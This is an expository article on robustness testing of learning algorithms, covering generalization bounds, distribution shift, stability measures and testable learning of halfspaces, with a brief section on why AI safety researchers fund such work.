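# Testing learning algorithms for robustness: where generality costs guarantees

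## What a learning guarantee promises and how it is tested

A learning algorithm takes examples and returns a rule for new cases. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam, and a diagnostic model learns from scans whose diagnosis doctors already know. For some of these algorithms, mathematicians have proved a guarantee, such as that the rule's error stays below a certain figure or that the algorithm finishes within a certain time. A guarantee holds only under assumptions about the data, most commonly that the new cases come from the same source as the training examples. This assumption often fails in practice. When a hospital buys a new scanner or spammers change their wording, the proof is still correct, but the guarantee no longer applies.

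To test robustness, a tester breaks one of an existing algorithm's assumptions by a known amount and measures how much worse the algorithm does. Theorists work on the same problem by proving guarantees that need weaker assumptions. These guarantees cover more cases but are usually weaker. For instance, they may allow a larger error or require far more data to reach the same error.

Ordinary evaluation has mostly relied on held-out data that "looks similar" to the training data, as *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) puts it, so it leaves open how well a model will perform on data that differs. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022), Namkoong, Ma and Glynn took the position of an analyst in 2015 who wants to predict which people use healthcare services. They trained two standard models, one with gradient-boosted trees and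 one with random forests (both methods combine many decision trees). The models were almost equally accurate on fresh data from 2015, which gave the analyst no reason to prefer either, but their accuracy diverged dramatically on data from later years.

### Samples, losses and hypothesis classes

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the standard setting with an example about papayas. A newcomer to an island wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. She buys some papayas and tastes them. Each one gives her an input (colour and softness) and a label (tasty or not), and these labelled examples are her sample. The papayas at the market follow a probability distribution that she does not know.

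The loss is the penalty for a single prediction. In classification it is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss over the sample is the training error, and the average loss over the whole distribution is the true error. A practitioner cares about the true error but can compute only the training error.

She also cannot consider every possible rule. A rule that repeats the known label for each papaya in the sample and answers "not tasty" for all others has zero training error, but its true error is one half in the textbook's example, where half of all papayas are tasty. So the learner chooses a set of candidate rules in advance, called a hypothesis class, such as all rectangles in the plane of colour and softness. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training, picks the rule in the class with the lowest average loss on the training data.

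How much anyone can prove about ERM depends on whether some rule in the class makes no errors. Realizable learning, the setting of the model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, assumes that one does. Agnostic learning, which David Haussler formalised in 1992, allows arbitrary labels. For example, two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different. No algorithm can then guarantee a small error, so the aim is to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class.

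The underlying problem is misspecification, which means that no member of the class describes the data correctly. An agnostic guarantee still holds under misspecification, but it may not be useful. If the best available rectangle gets 40% of papayas wrong, a learner can meet the guarantee and still get about 40% wrong.

### One guarantee with numbers

Suppose the class has 1,000 rules, the sample has 10,000 independent examples, and the learner wants 95% confidence. It is easiest to begin with a single rule that somebody chose before looking at the data. Its training error is an average of 10,000 independent zeros and ones, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expected value. With m examples, the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most

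2 exp(−2mε²).

For a gap of 0.023 and 10,000 examples this comes to about 5 in 100,000.

ERM, however, chooses its rule after looking at the data. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explains why that matters: the chosen rule depends on every example in the sample, so its losses on those examples are no longer independent of one another, and the inequality does not apply to it directly. The way round this is to bound the gap for all 1,000 rules at once. The chance that at least one of them has too large a gap is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is 1,000 times 5 in 100,000, or 5%. In general,

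ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m ),

where |H| is the number of rules and δ the permitted chance of failure. With 95% confidence, then, training error and true error lie within about 2.3 percentage points of each other for every rule in the class, whichever of them ERM picks. The 95% refers to the draw of the sample. Up to one sample in twenty may be so unrepresentative that the bound fails for some rule.

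The rule that ERM picks may look up to 2.3 points better than it is, and the best rule in the class may look up to 2.3 points worse, so ERM's choice has a true error within about 4.6 points of the best. If the problem is known to be realizable, meaning that some rule in the class is perfect, the textbook gives a much stronger bound, ln(|H|/δ)/m, which limits the true error to 0.1% for the same data and class. Without that assumption, the margin is more than forty times as large, and the guarantee limits the error only relative to that of the best rule in the class.

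This particular argument guarantees almost nothing for large models. Sutherland applies it to a 100-megabyte neural network, small by current standards, and finds that it needs about 28 billion examples to show that ERM comes within 20 points of the best, at only 50% confidence. The argument is loose because it adds up a separate risk for each network, even when two networks differ by only 0.00001 in one parameter and make nearly all the same mistakes.

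### When the data in use are different

All of this assumes that tomorrow's papayas come from the same distribution as the sample. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data met in use. The probability of an example with input x and label y can be written as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the usual kinds of shift by holding one factor fixed and letting the other change.

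Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. More green papayas arrive than before, but a green papaya is as likely to be tasty as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the inputs that go with each label look the same, as when a good season brings more tasty papayas. Under what many authors call concept shift, the relation between input and label changes but the distribution of inputs does not. The market sells the same mix of colours, but growers have switched to a variety that is sweetest when green.

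Label shift is easy to mistake for covariate shift. Suppose half of all papayas are tasty, and 60% of the tasty ones and 20% of the others are orange. An orange papaya then has a 75% chance of being tasty. In a season when 80% of papayas are tasty, that chance rises to 92%, even though the percentage of orange papayas in each group is the same. A correction for covariate shift assumes that the chance stays at 75%, so it would give wrong results here.

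One way to measure the size of a shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A wrong answer from a rule is one such event, so if the joint distribution of inputs and labels in use is at distance 0.1 from the one in training, the error of any fixed rule can rise by at most 10 percentage points. *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) uses the same link between total variation distance and bounded losses to limit the gap between training error and true error.

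In the worked example, the error in use is therefore at most the training error plus 2.3 points plus another 10. ERM's gap to the best rule may grow by 20 points, because ERM's choice may get 10 points worse on the new data while another rule, mediocre on the old data, gets 10 points better. ERM may then end up 24.6 points behind the best rule for the new conditions. Four times as much training data would halve the 2.3 points, but no amount of data from the old distribution would reduce the 10.

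Total variation is a coarse measure of shift, and theorists have looked for finer ones. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) still bounds the error in use by the error on the training distribution plus a measure of shift. It also lets labels be random for a given input, which allows for label noise and for causes that the inputs do not record.

### Generality and its price

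Generality is the range of data distributions, tasks and violations over which an algorithm is usable or its guarantee holds, so claims of generality can mean quite different things. A guarantee may hold for more distributions, as when agnostic learning drops the requirement that a perfect rule exists. An algorithm may handle more tasks, which usually means searching a larger class. Or a guarantee may tolerate larger violations, such as a total variation distance of 0.2 when an earlier guarantee allowed only 0.1. Progress on one need not bring progress on another. For example, a method that handles severe covariate shift can still fail as soon as the relation between inputs and labels changes.

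Greater generality can also have several drawbacks. It can reduce accuracy, as in the step from 0.1 points to 4.6. It can require more examples. With a million rules in the class, the learner needs about 16,500 examples to keep the margin of 2.3 points that 10,000 examples gave for a thousand rules. It can also increase running time. A computer can easily make the ten million predictions needed to check 1,000 rules on 10,000 examples, but checking every possible setting of a large network is infeasible. Running time can become the main obstacle even for halfspaces, which classify points by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. Finally, some guarantees keep their low error only because the algorithm is allowed to refuse to answer on a particular input or to reject a data set entirely.

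Part of this loss is unavoidable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that without prior assumptions about the data distribution, no algorithm can guarantee a predictor as good as the best possible one. Another part comes from weak proofs, as with Sutherland's figure of 28 billion examples. A bound that grows under weaker assumptions could have either cause, so an experiment in which the algorithm fails is better evidence that the loss is real.

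### The steps of a test

A robustness test can follow a short list, which the worked bound fills in as follows.

1. Write down the claim, with its numbers. Here it is that, with 95% confidence, the true error of each of 1,000 rules lies within 2.3 points of its training error. Suppose ERM's rule has a training error of 5%; its true error is then at most 7.3%.
2. List the assumptions. The examples are independent, they come from the distribution that the rule will meet in use, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and somebody fixed the class before seeing the data. The claim does not need a perfect rule or any particular shape of distribution.
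3. Choose one assumption to violate and leave the others alone. Here it is the assumption of a common distribution, and the size of the violation is the total variation distance t.
4. Choose the quantity to measure: the error rate on the shifted data.
5. Fix a baseline and a failure level before running anything. The baseline can be the rule that always predicts the commoner label, scored on the same shifted data. The failure level can be an error of 15%.
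6. Find the break point, the smallest violation at which performance falls below that level. The tester increases t until the error passes 15%.

A different choice at the third step gives a different test. If the 10,000 examples are really 2,000 papayas entered five times each, they are not independent, and the correct margin is 5.1 points instead of 2.3. Comparing ERM with the crude baseline rule matters because a shift in the data can make the task itself harder. If the crude rule gets worse just as fast as ERM, the tester has learned more about the new data than about ERM.

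The guarantee in the worked bound allows an error of 7.3% plus 100t percentage points, which reaches 15% at t = 0.077. Beyond that distance, the guarantee no longer rules out failure.

The algorithm may stay below 15% error under larger shifts than the guarantee allows. Suppose its true error is 7.3%, and the tester mixes in a share t of a new kind of papaya that never occurred in training and on which the rule is wrong half the time. The total variation distance is again t, but the average error passes 15% only at t = 0.18. Both break points are correct, because the guarantee covers the worst shift of each size and the experiment covers only the shift that the tester tried.

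Robustness research has often worked in the other order, fixing the size of the shift and then asking how bad performance could get. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* does this for a medical diagnostic model, and the worst case it finds has an age distribution quite unlike the observed one. This approach requires someone to decide how large a shift to plan for, and Namkoong and colleagues argue that analysts and engineers find it easier to name a tolerable amount of error or monetary loss. They define a system's stability as the smallest shift that raises its average loss to a chosen threshold, which formalizes the break point. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also describes measures of this type as more intuitive, and *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduces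 one that covers both corrupted data and changes in the mix of subpopulations.

Namkoong and colleagues measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, taken over the new distribution. They show that the smallest shift that raises the average loss to a given level always multiplies the weight of each case by an exponential function of its loss. In the papaya example, raising the error from 7.3% to 15% takes a divergence of about 0.034, and the shift roughly doubles the weight of every papaya the rule misclassifies.

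However, this divergence is infinite whenever the new data contain something that had probability zero before, so it gives no finite distance for the coin-flip papayas, which broke the rule at a total variation distance of 0.18. According to the paper, this restriction matters little in practice because the measure is applied to real-valued costs, which often have a long, continuous range.

Testing for disaster also takes more data than testing for mild deterioration. Namkoong and colleagues prove that a distant failure threshold makes stability much harder to estimate for long-tailed quantities, such as delays that are usually short but occasionally enormous. If delays follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, halving the estimation error takes roughly four times the data when the threshold is 2 and about sixteen times when it is 4. No estimator can do substantially better across all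 distributions with tails of this type.

### Why AI safety researchers want such tests

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded 255,160 dollars to Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford. His was one of 37 research teams chosen to share about 7 million dollars from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to the institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. In the grant summary, *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, Liang starts from the requirement that a deployed system's behaviour rest on "well-understood, realistic, and empirically testable assumptions". He objects that existing methods handle only a single specified set of testing conditions, and that most systems cannot detect when their assumptions have failed, so they keep making predictions, often with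 no sign of the failure.

Percy Liang proposed to train models for the worst distribution within a "safe" family instead of for one distribution, to develop algorithms that recover the process behind the data, and to run checks during use that trigger a fallback when an assumption breaks. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) describes one result, a system that translates questions into logical forms and abstains when it cannot be sure of the translation. Under modelling assumptions, the system is provably right every time it answers, though it leaves some questions unanswered to achieve this. It also worked on a standard set of questions about US geography. The proof depends on the modelling assumptions, so a tester would want to know what the system does when they are false.

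The papaya bound limits the average error to 7.3%, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. This is also why Liang wants systems to be able to abstain. In an interview with Marquart (2018), in *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, he calls average accuracy "not a good interface for AI safety" and asks what anyone should do with a system that is 80 percent reliable. If someone asks how many painkillers to take, he would rather have a system that can say "I don't know".

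*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), addresses many of the same concerns. A model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely elsewhere, because the inputs shift, an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt, or the training reward poorly captured what people wanted. AISI wants theory that can predict, detect or prevent such failures. One of its questions concerns regret, the reward lost over a run of decisions, in environments with irreversible traps. The agenda is part of AISI's *The Alignment Project*, which offered funding of up to £1 million and has closed to applications.

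AISI also wants guarantees for agents that "can actually run on frontier-scale hardware". Some of the most general results in learning theory concern Solomonoff inductors, idealised predictors that weigh every computable explanation of their data. No computer can run one, so the steps above can't be used to test it. AISI instead asks for a language of hypotheses in which the optimal plan and the regret can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the description. It says it knows of no prior work on this question.

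## Checking the training data against an algorithm's assumptions

A tester can sometimes check an algorithm's assumptions on the training data before relying on the result. Theorists have worked out the resources such checks require mainly for halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Below, d is the number of features, opt is the error of the best halfspace, and ε is the extra error the learner may add.

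### What each assumption buys

If some halfspace labels every example correctly, linear programming can find one in time polynomial in d, whatever the distribution of the inputs, because each example puts one linear inequality on the weights. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, contrast this with the noisy case, which is intractable unless the learner can assume something about the inputs.

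When some labels are wrong, the inequalities contradict one another, and the learner cannot satisfy them all. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) shows that choosing which to give up can be computationally hard. Suppose a conjunction, such as "orange and soft and heavy", gives the right label for 99% of the examples. A conjunction is itself a halfspace, so a halfspace with 99% accuracy exists, but finding one that is right on even 51% of the examples is NP-hard.

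That leaves open whether a learner could do better by returning another kind of rule. According to *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013), the best guarantee then known for a polynomial-time algorithm allowed an error of about d/log d times opt. With d = 100 features, this factor is around 20, so the algorithm guarantees nothing even when the best halfspace has an error of only 5%. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant factor, whatever rule it returns, assuming that nobody can efficiently certify that a random system of parity equations has no good approximate solution. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, derived hardness from a better understood assumption, the difficulty of finding short vectors in a lattice.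 These results all rest on unproven assumptions, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, knew of no algorithm for the general problem that beats exponential time in d, despite decades of research.

This changes if we assume that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, meaning that the features are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Polynomial regression then reaches error opt + ε in time d^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For a fixed ε this is polynomial in d, though for ε = 0.1 the exponent is around 100 before constants and logarithms. A much faster algorithm is unlikely to exist, because Tiegel shows that under the same lattice assumption the exponent must grow almost as fast as 1/ε², even for Gaussian inputs.

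A learner can avoid the large exponent by accepting a weaker error bound. For Gaussian inputs and arbitrary labels, *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) describes two options. A learner can reach error opt + ε in time d^Õ(1/ε²), or it can run in time polynomial in d/ε and reach only a constant multiple of opt, plus ε. If the best halfspace has an error of 5% and the constant is 3, the second bound allows 15% plus ε. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan mention an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed constant above 1, but the hardness results imply that its running time must grow steeply as the constant approaches 1.

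Another option is to assume something about the labels. Under Massart noise, a halfspace produces the labels, and each label then flips independently with a probability chosen by an adversary. This probability may depend on the input but stays below some rate η < 1/2. The learner can then achieve both the small error and the short running time, at least for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin.

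| Labels | Inputs | Error bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Any | ε | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Arbitrary | Any | opt + ε | Exponential in d for the best known algorithms |
| Arbitrary | Gaussian | opt + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Arbitrary | Gaussian | constant × opt + ε | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Massart noise | Gaussian | opt + ε | Polynomial in d and 1/ε, boundary through the origin |

### Learners that may reject their data

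The guarantees in the last three rows apply only if the inputs are Gaussian, and the user may never notice when they fail. Fresh data reveal the error of the learner's rule, but *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) points out that they do not reveal how that error compares with opt.

In an example from Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, someone runs a learner with ε = 0.01 and finds an error of 25% on fresh data. This could mean that every halfspace gets at least 24% wrong and the learner has succeeded, or that a nearly perfect halfspace exists and the learner missed it because the inputs violated its assumption. With clean labels, opt (the lowest error any halfspace can achieve) would be zero, so any large error would mean the learner had failed.

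Their answer is the tester-learner, a pair of algorithms in which the tester accepts or rejects the data and the learner returns a rule. The pair must meet two conditions.

- **Soundness** (which they call composability): for every distribution of inputs and labels, if the tester says yes with probability at least 1/4, the learner's error is at most opt + ε with high probability.
- **Completeness**: if the inputs really are Gaussian, the tester says yes with probability at least 3/4.

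Repeating the test brings these probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as the user wants. Either condition is trivial to meet alone, because a tester that always rejects is sound and one that always accepts is complete. Even together, the conditions allow the tester to accept or reject when the inputs are not Gaussian but the learner would have succeeded anyway.

A tester-learner may return no hypothesis, but when it does return one, the error bound doesn't depend on an unchecked assumption about the inputs. The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the training data. TDS and PQ learning address the separate problem of checking the data encountered in use.

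### Why the test need not establish that data are Gaussian

No finite sample can settle whether the inputs are Gaussian. Gollakota and colleagues show this with a construction that works even for a single feature. Their unknown distribution picks numbers at random from a very long list that was itself drawn from a Gaussian. If the list has 10 billion numbers, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 0.5% chance of containing a repeat, and without repeats it looks exactly like a Gaussian sample. Yet the total variation distance between the unknown distribution and the Gaussian is 1, the largest possible, because the Gaussian gives probability zero to any finite list.

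For yes/no features, a test is possible but needs far too many examples to be practical. Deciding whether 100 such features are uniform and independent, in total variation distance, takes on the order of 2^50 examples, or about 10^15.

However, this fake Gaussian doesn't harm a halfspace learner. If the list is long enough, every halfspace contains nearly the same fraction of the list as of the true Gaussian. The tester therefore has to check only the properties of the Gaussian that the proof of the learner's guarantee uses, and we need to look at the learner to identify them.

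### Polynomial regression, step by step

Write +1 for a tasty papaya and −1 for the others. The learner chooses a degree k and does the following.

1. For each example, compute every product of features up to degree k, such as x₁, x₁x₂ and x₂³.
2. Find the polynomial p, a weighted sum of these products, that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| over the training data, where y is the label. Linear programming can do this.
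3. Choose the cut-off between −1 and +1 that gives the fewest training errors, and predict +1 wherever p(x) lies above it.

Applying a cut-off to the fitted polynomial p does nearly as well as the best halfspace if some polynomial q of degree k is, on average, within ε of that halfspace's ±1 output. The halfspace mislabels a fraction opt of the data, and its output differs from the label by 2 on each mistake, so q is at an average distance of at most 2·opt + ε from the labels. The fitted polynomial is at least as close. If the cut-off is picked at random between −1 and +1, the chance of misclassifying an example x is at most half the distance between p(x) and its label. The average error is therefore at most opt + ε/2, and the best cut-off does at least as well as the average one. This bounds the training error, and the true error can exceed it by the usual gap between the two.

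The argument depends on the existence of q. A polynomial approximates a step poorly in two places. Near the boundary, the step jumps from −1 to +1 while a polynomial climbs gradually, and far from the centre, a polynomial grows without bound. These errors matter little for Gaussian data, because few points fall into any thin strip, wherever the boundary lies, and very few lie far from the centre. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan call these properties anti-concentration and concentration, and prove that a suitable q exists for any distribution with both.

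### The moment check

The tester must still verify the two properties in every direction at once, and there are infinitely many directions. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester does this using moments, which are the averages of products of features.

1. For each feature, estimate how often its absolute value exceeds a large bound, and say no if this happens too often.
2. Draw fresh examples and discard those with a feature beyond the bound. This matters because a few enormous values could otherwise ruin the averages.
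3. Compute the average of every product of features up to a degree Δ, and compare it with the value for a Gaussian. That value is zero if any feature appears to an odd power. For even powers it is easy to calculate: the average of x₁² is 1, that of x₁⁴ is 3, and that of x₁²x₂² is 1.
4. Say no if any average is off by more than 1/(2d^Δ). Otherwise say yes.

The tester does not use the labels. Its soundness proof shows that any distribution with nearly Gaussian moments up to degree Δ is concentrated and anti-concentrated in every direction.

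Suppose the features are independent fair coin flips between −1 and +1. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and all moments up to degree 3 match the Gaussian ones. The data fail the check at degree 4, because the average of x₁⁴ is 1 instead of 3. They do violate anti-concentration, since half of the points lie exactly on the hyperplane x₁ = 1. But the same regression can learn halfspaces on coin flips in about the same time. The Gaussian tester therefore rejects data on which the learner would have succeeded, which the definition allows.

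The original tester and learner need time d^Õ(1/ε⁴), compared with d^Õ(1/ε²) for learning without a test. Gollakota and colleagues removed the difference with sandwiching polynomials. These are two polynomials for each halfspace, one never above its output and one never below, whose averages under the Gaussian are within ε of the halfspace's own. With an ordinary polynomial approximation q to a halfspace f, the error |q − f| is not a polynomial, so matching moments does not directly control its average. The gap between the two sandwiching polynomials is a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same under the Gaussian and on any data with nearly the same moments, and the halfspace always lies between them.

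Conversely, if every distribution whose moments nearly match the target's gives each rule in a class the same average value as the target does, up to ε, then that class must have sandwiching polynomials with small coefficients. This result extended the method to any fixed combination of a constant number of halfspaces, such as a polygon, and to target distributions other than the Gaussian, as long as the tester knows their moments. *Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2024) uses a moment-matching tester for rules that classify by the sign of a polynomial and so can have curved boundaries.

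### What the check costs

With d features, the number of products of up to k features, allowing repeated features and including the constant 1, is the binomial coefficient C(d + k, k). For 20 features and degree 4, this is 10,626. For 100 features, it is about 4.6 million at degree 4 and 1.7 billion at degree 6.

A computer can handle 4.6 million averages, but the required precision is harder to reach. With 20 features and degree 4, the formula in the tester's last step allows a deviation of 1/320,000. The average of x₁x₂ over m Gaussian examples has a standard error of 1/√m, so reducing the error to that size takes about 100 billion examples.

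Degree 4 is also far too low for the proof. At ε = 0.1, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's formulas require moments up to degree 281,101 and a regression of degree 122,080. These degrees are so high partly because the argument is loose, as later work showed by reducing the exponent from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². But hardness results for learning, even without testing, rule out an exponent much below 1/ε², so no better test can achieve the full opt + ε guarantee with little computation.

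### Where testing costs far more than learning

For halfspaces, then, the test does not change the order of the running time. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that for two other classes, learners that make assumptions about their inputs have no equally efficient tester.

Ordinary learners handle two classes of rules in time 2^Õ(√d) for a fixed ε, but any tester-learner needs 2^Ω(d) for either class, so its exponent grows at least in proportion to d. The first class is convex sets under Gaussian inputs, where a rule answers "yes" inside some convex region and "no" outside. The second is monotone functions of yes/no features under uniform inputs, where switching a feature from no to yes never turns a positive answer negative.

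The proof for convex sets uses the fake Gaussian again. It starts with a long list of points drawn from a Gaussian in d dimensions. When d is large, a small fraction of the points can be dropped so that no remaining point lies in the convex hull of the others. Each remaining point is then labeled by a coin toss. The convex hull of the points labeled heads contains none of the points labeled tails, so a convex set fits the data perfectly even though the labels are random. The tester cannot distinguish the list from a true Gaussian, so completeness requires it to accept. But a learner that has seen only a small part of the list has no information about the other points' labels, so soundness fails.

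The theorem applies to testers whether or not they read the labels. It gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed, so a faster computer would not help. However, the bound is asymptotic, ruling out tester-learners that use up to 2^(0.01d) examples only when the number of features, d, is large enough. The value of 2^(0.01d) is 2 for 100 features and about a million for 2,000.

The result also limits ordinary learners. Some distributions are not uniform, even though every group of d^0.99 features looks almost perfectly uniform and independent. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan show that no algorithm can learn monotone functions with arbitrary labels on all such distributions in less than 2^Ω(d) time. If one could, checking these groups, which takes less time than that, would turn it into a tester-learner that the theorem rules out. The 2^Õ(√d) learner therefore depends heavily on exact uniformity.

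Gollakota and colleagues showed that Rademacher complexity is a general measure of how much data testable learning needs. It is the degree to which the best rule in a class can match random labels on a sample of a given size. If it falls below ε/5 at m examples, a tester-learner needs only about 1/ε² examples more than m. If it is still above 5ε at M examples, any tester-learner needs at least on the order of √M examples. When Rademacher complexity is small, training error is close to true error for every rule in the class at once, which is how the papaya bound worked. Testable learning requires this property, while ordinary learning with a known input distribution can succeed without it, as it does for convex sets.

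### Polynomial time and whole families of inputs

The tester-learners described so far inherit the large exponent 1/ε² in their running time. Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces*, built the first one that runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. But its error bound for arbitrary labels and Gaussian inputs rises to a constant multiple of opt, plus ε, as it does without a test. The halfspaces must also pass through the origin.

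Their algorithm first finds a candidate boundary by running gradient descent on a smooth substitute for the error rate. It then checks moments only among the points in a narrow band around that boundary. Across the full dataset, the regions that matter for the proof hold a smaller share of the points than the fixed error of a moment test. Within the band, their share is large enough that a crude low-degree test works. Unlike the earlier moment checks, this test uses the labels, because the candidate depends on them.

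All these testers compare the data with one target distribution and may reject well-behaved data that differ from it. In *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces*, Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues (2023) therefore studied universal tester-learners, which must accept every distribution in a family. Their family contains the distributions that satisfy a Poincaré inequality and some mild conditions on spread. Under this inequality, no function can vary much over the data while changing slowly everywhere. Two well-separated clusters violate it, because a function can be 0 on one cluster and 1 on the other and change only in the empty space between them. All strongly log-concave distributions satisfy it, including the Gaussian and many other single-peaked distributions with thin tails.

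Without a target distribution, the tester has no correct moments to compare against, so it checks a relation between the data's own moments. Let Z be the squared distance of a point from the centre along some direction parallel to the candidate boundary. By a classical inequality, Z exceeds half its average with probability at least E[Z]²/(4E[Z²]). For a standard Gaussian, E[Z] is 1 and E[Z²] is 3, so at least 1/12 of the points lie well away from the centre. This weak form of anti-concentration is enough for the proof. The tester only has to confirm that E[Z²] is at most a constant times E[Z]² in all directions, which a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation, can certify in polynomial time.

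The universal tester is much more general than its predecessors and about as fast as the polynomial-time one. With arbitrary labels, its error guarantee is still only a constant multiple of opt, and it holds only for boundaries through the origin. Under Massart noise, the guarantee improves to opt + ε and the tester accepts an even larger family, but the user has to know that the noise is Massart.

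*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) also accepts a family of input distributions and extends to intersections of halfspaces. Its tester divides the space into cells and uses fresh samples to check each cell's share of the data, diameter and moments before it runs polynomial regression. The method builds on a weak learner. For a parameter c = 0.4, if the best rule has an error of at most 35.7%, the weak learner's error is at most 46.7%, slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

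### Testing the noise in the labels

A learner may also make assumptions about the label noise. In the table above, the problem took much less computation when the noise was assumed to be Massart. Goel and colleagues recently gave the first efficient test of this assumption. Their polynomial-time algorithm must accept when the inputs are Gaussian and the noise is Massart, with flip probabilities at most some constant below 1/2. Whenever it accepts, the error is at most opt + ε, even if the labels are arbitrary.

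The algorithm takes a candidate halfspace from any existing learner for Massart noise and tries to certify that no other halfspace is much better. Two halfspaces differ only in the region where they disagree, so another halfspace can have lower error only if the candidate gets more than half of the labels there wrong, which never happens for the best candidate under Massart noise. Checking every other halfspace individually would take exponential time, so the tester cuts the space into thin slabs parallel to the candidate's boundary and compares low-degree moments in each slab with Gaussian ones. This certifies that, for every other halfspace, the disagreement with the candidate is proportional to the angle between their boundaries, to within 1% plus a small additive error.

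A further test must account for the mislabelled points. Under Massart noise, the adversary chooses where labels are more likely to be flipped, so these points are not a random subset. The test therefore checks only upper bounds on certain averages. Removing points from a Gaussian sample cannot raise these averages, so the test still accepts.

This tester-learner runs much faster than the general one for arbitrary labels, but it may reject data with worse noise that the general one would accept. Goel and colleagues suggest combining the two by running the faster one first and the slower one only if the faster one rejects, so the test also determines which algorithm to use.

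The condition that flips stay clearly below 1/2 is necessary. At a rate of exactly 1/2, the labels are coin tosses, and ordinary learning is trivial because every rule has an error of 50%. Testable learning is hard in this case because the algorithm can accept only if it certifies that no halfspace does much better than 50%. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish some data sets with a hidden good halfspace from data with random labels. For statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages, the paper proves a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε²), as bad as for arbitrary labels.

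### Boundaries away from the origin

A boundary through the origin splits Gaussian data evenly. This is a severe restriction in practice, because a rule for a disease that affects 1% of patients needs a boundary far from the centre. Diakonikolas and colleagues extended noise testing to such halfspaces. Let γ be the share of the rarer class under the Gaussian. The running time of their algorithm is d raised to a power of log(1/γ) or log(1/ε), whichever is smaller, times a polynomial in 1/ε. This is quasi-polynomial, which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential.

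An error of one percentage point is negligible when the two classes are equally common, but it is as large as the entire rarer class when that class's share, γ, is 1%. Sandwiching polynomials with a small enough absolute error would need a degree of about 1/γ², which grows by a factor of 10,000 as γ falls from 1% to 0.01%. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead constructed polynomials whose error is small relative to the rarer class. Their degree grows with the sixth power of one plus the distance from the origin to the boundary. Over the same range of γ, that distance rises from 2.3 to 3.7, so the degree grows by a factor of only about eight.

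With the extra generality, the algorithm no longer runs in polynomial time, but testing doesn't cause most of the slowdown. Learners without a test already need d^Ω(log(1/ε)) time here, at least if they are statistical query algorithms. The test adds to the running time when the noise rate η is high. The exponent grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 4 for a noise rate of 25% and 100 for 45%, and the paper proves a nearly matching lower bound for testers of the same type. The algorithm is also guaranteed to accept only when the inputs are Gaussian, so this result does not extend the universal testers.

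### Testing against a limited set of questions

Every tester above ignores differences from the Gaussian that would not affect its learner. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) study this idea by itself in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*. They fix a class of yes/no rules, called distinguishers, and define the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in how often any rule in the class outputs yes. If the class contains every possible rule, this is total variation distance. With a smaller class, the distance ignores more differences and the test needs far fewer examples. For 100 yes/no features and a distance of 0.05, testing against halfspaces takes around 40,000 examples, ignoring constants, whereas the test for total variation distance needed more than 10^15.

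One example is a set of medical records from patients with some disease. A tester checks whether any small decision tree picks out a group that is more common among these patients than in the population. If a tree selects 30% of the patients and 20% of the population, the distance between the patients and the population is at least 0.1.

We can use any tester-learner to answer such questions. We mix the two sets of records in equal parts, label the patients 1 and the others 0, and run the tester-learner to predict the label. The lowest possible error is 1/2 minus half the distance between the two distributions, or 45% for a distance of 0.1. If the tester-learner rejects, or returns a rule whose error is clearly below 50%, the distributions differ.

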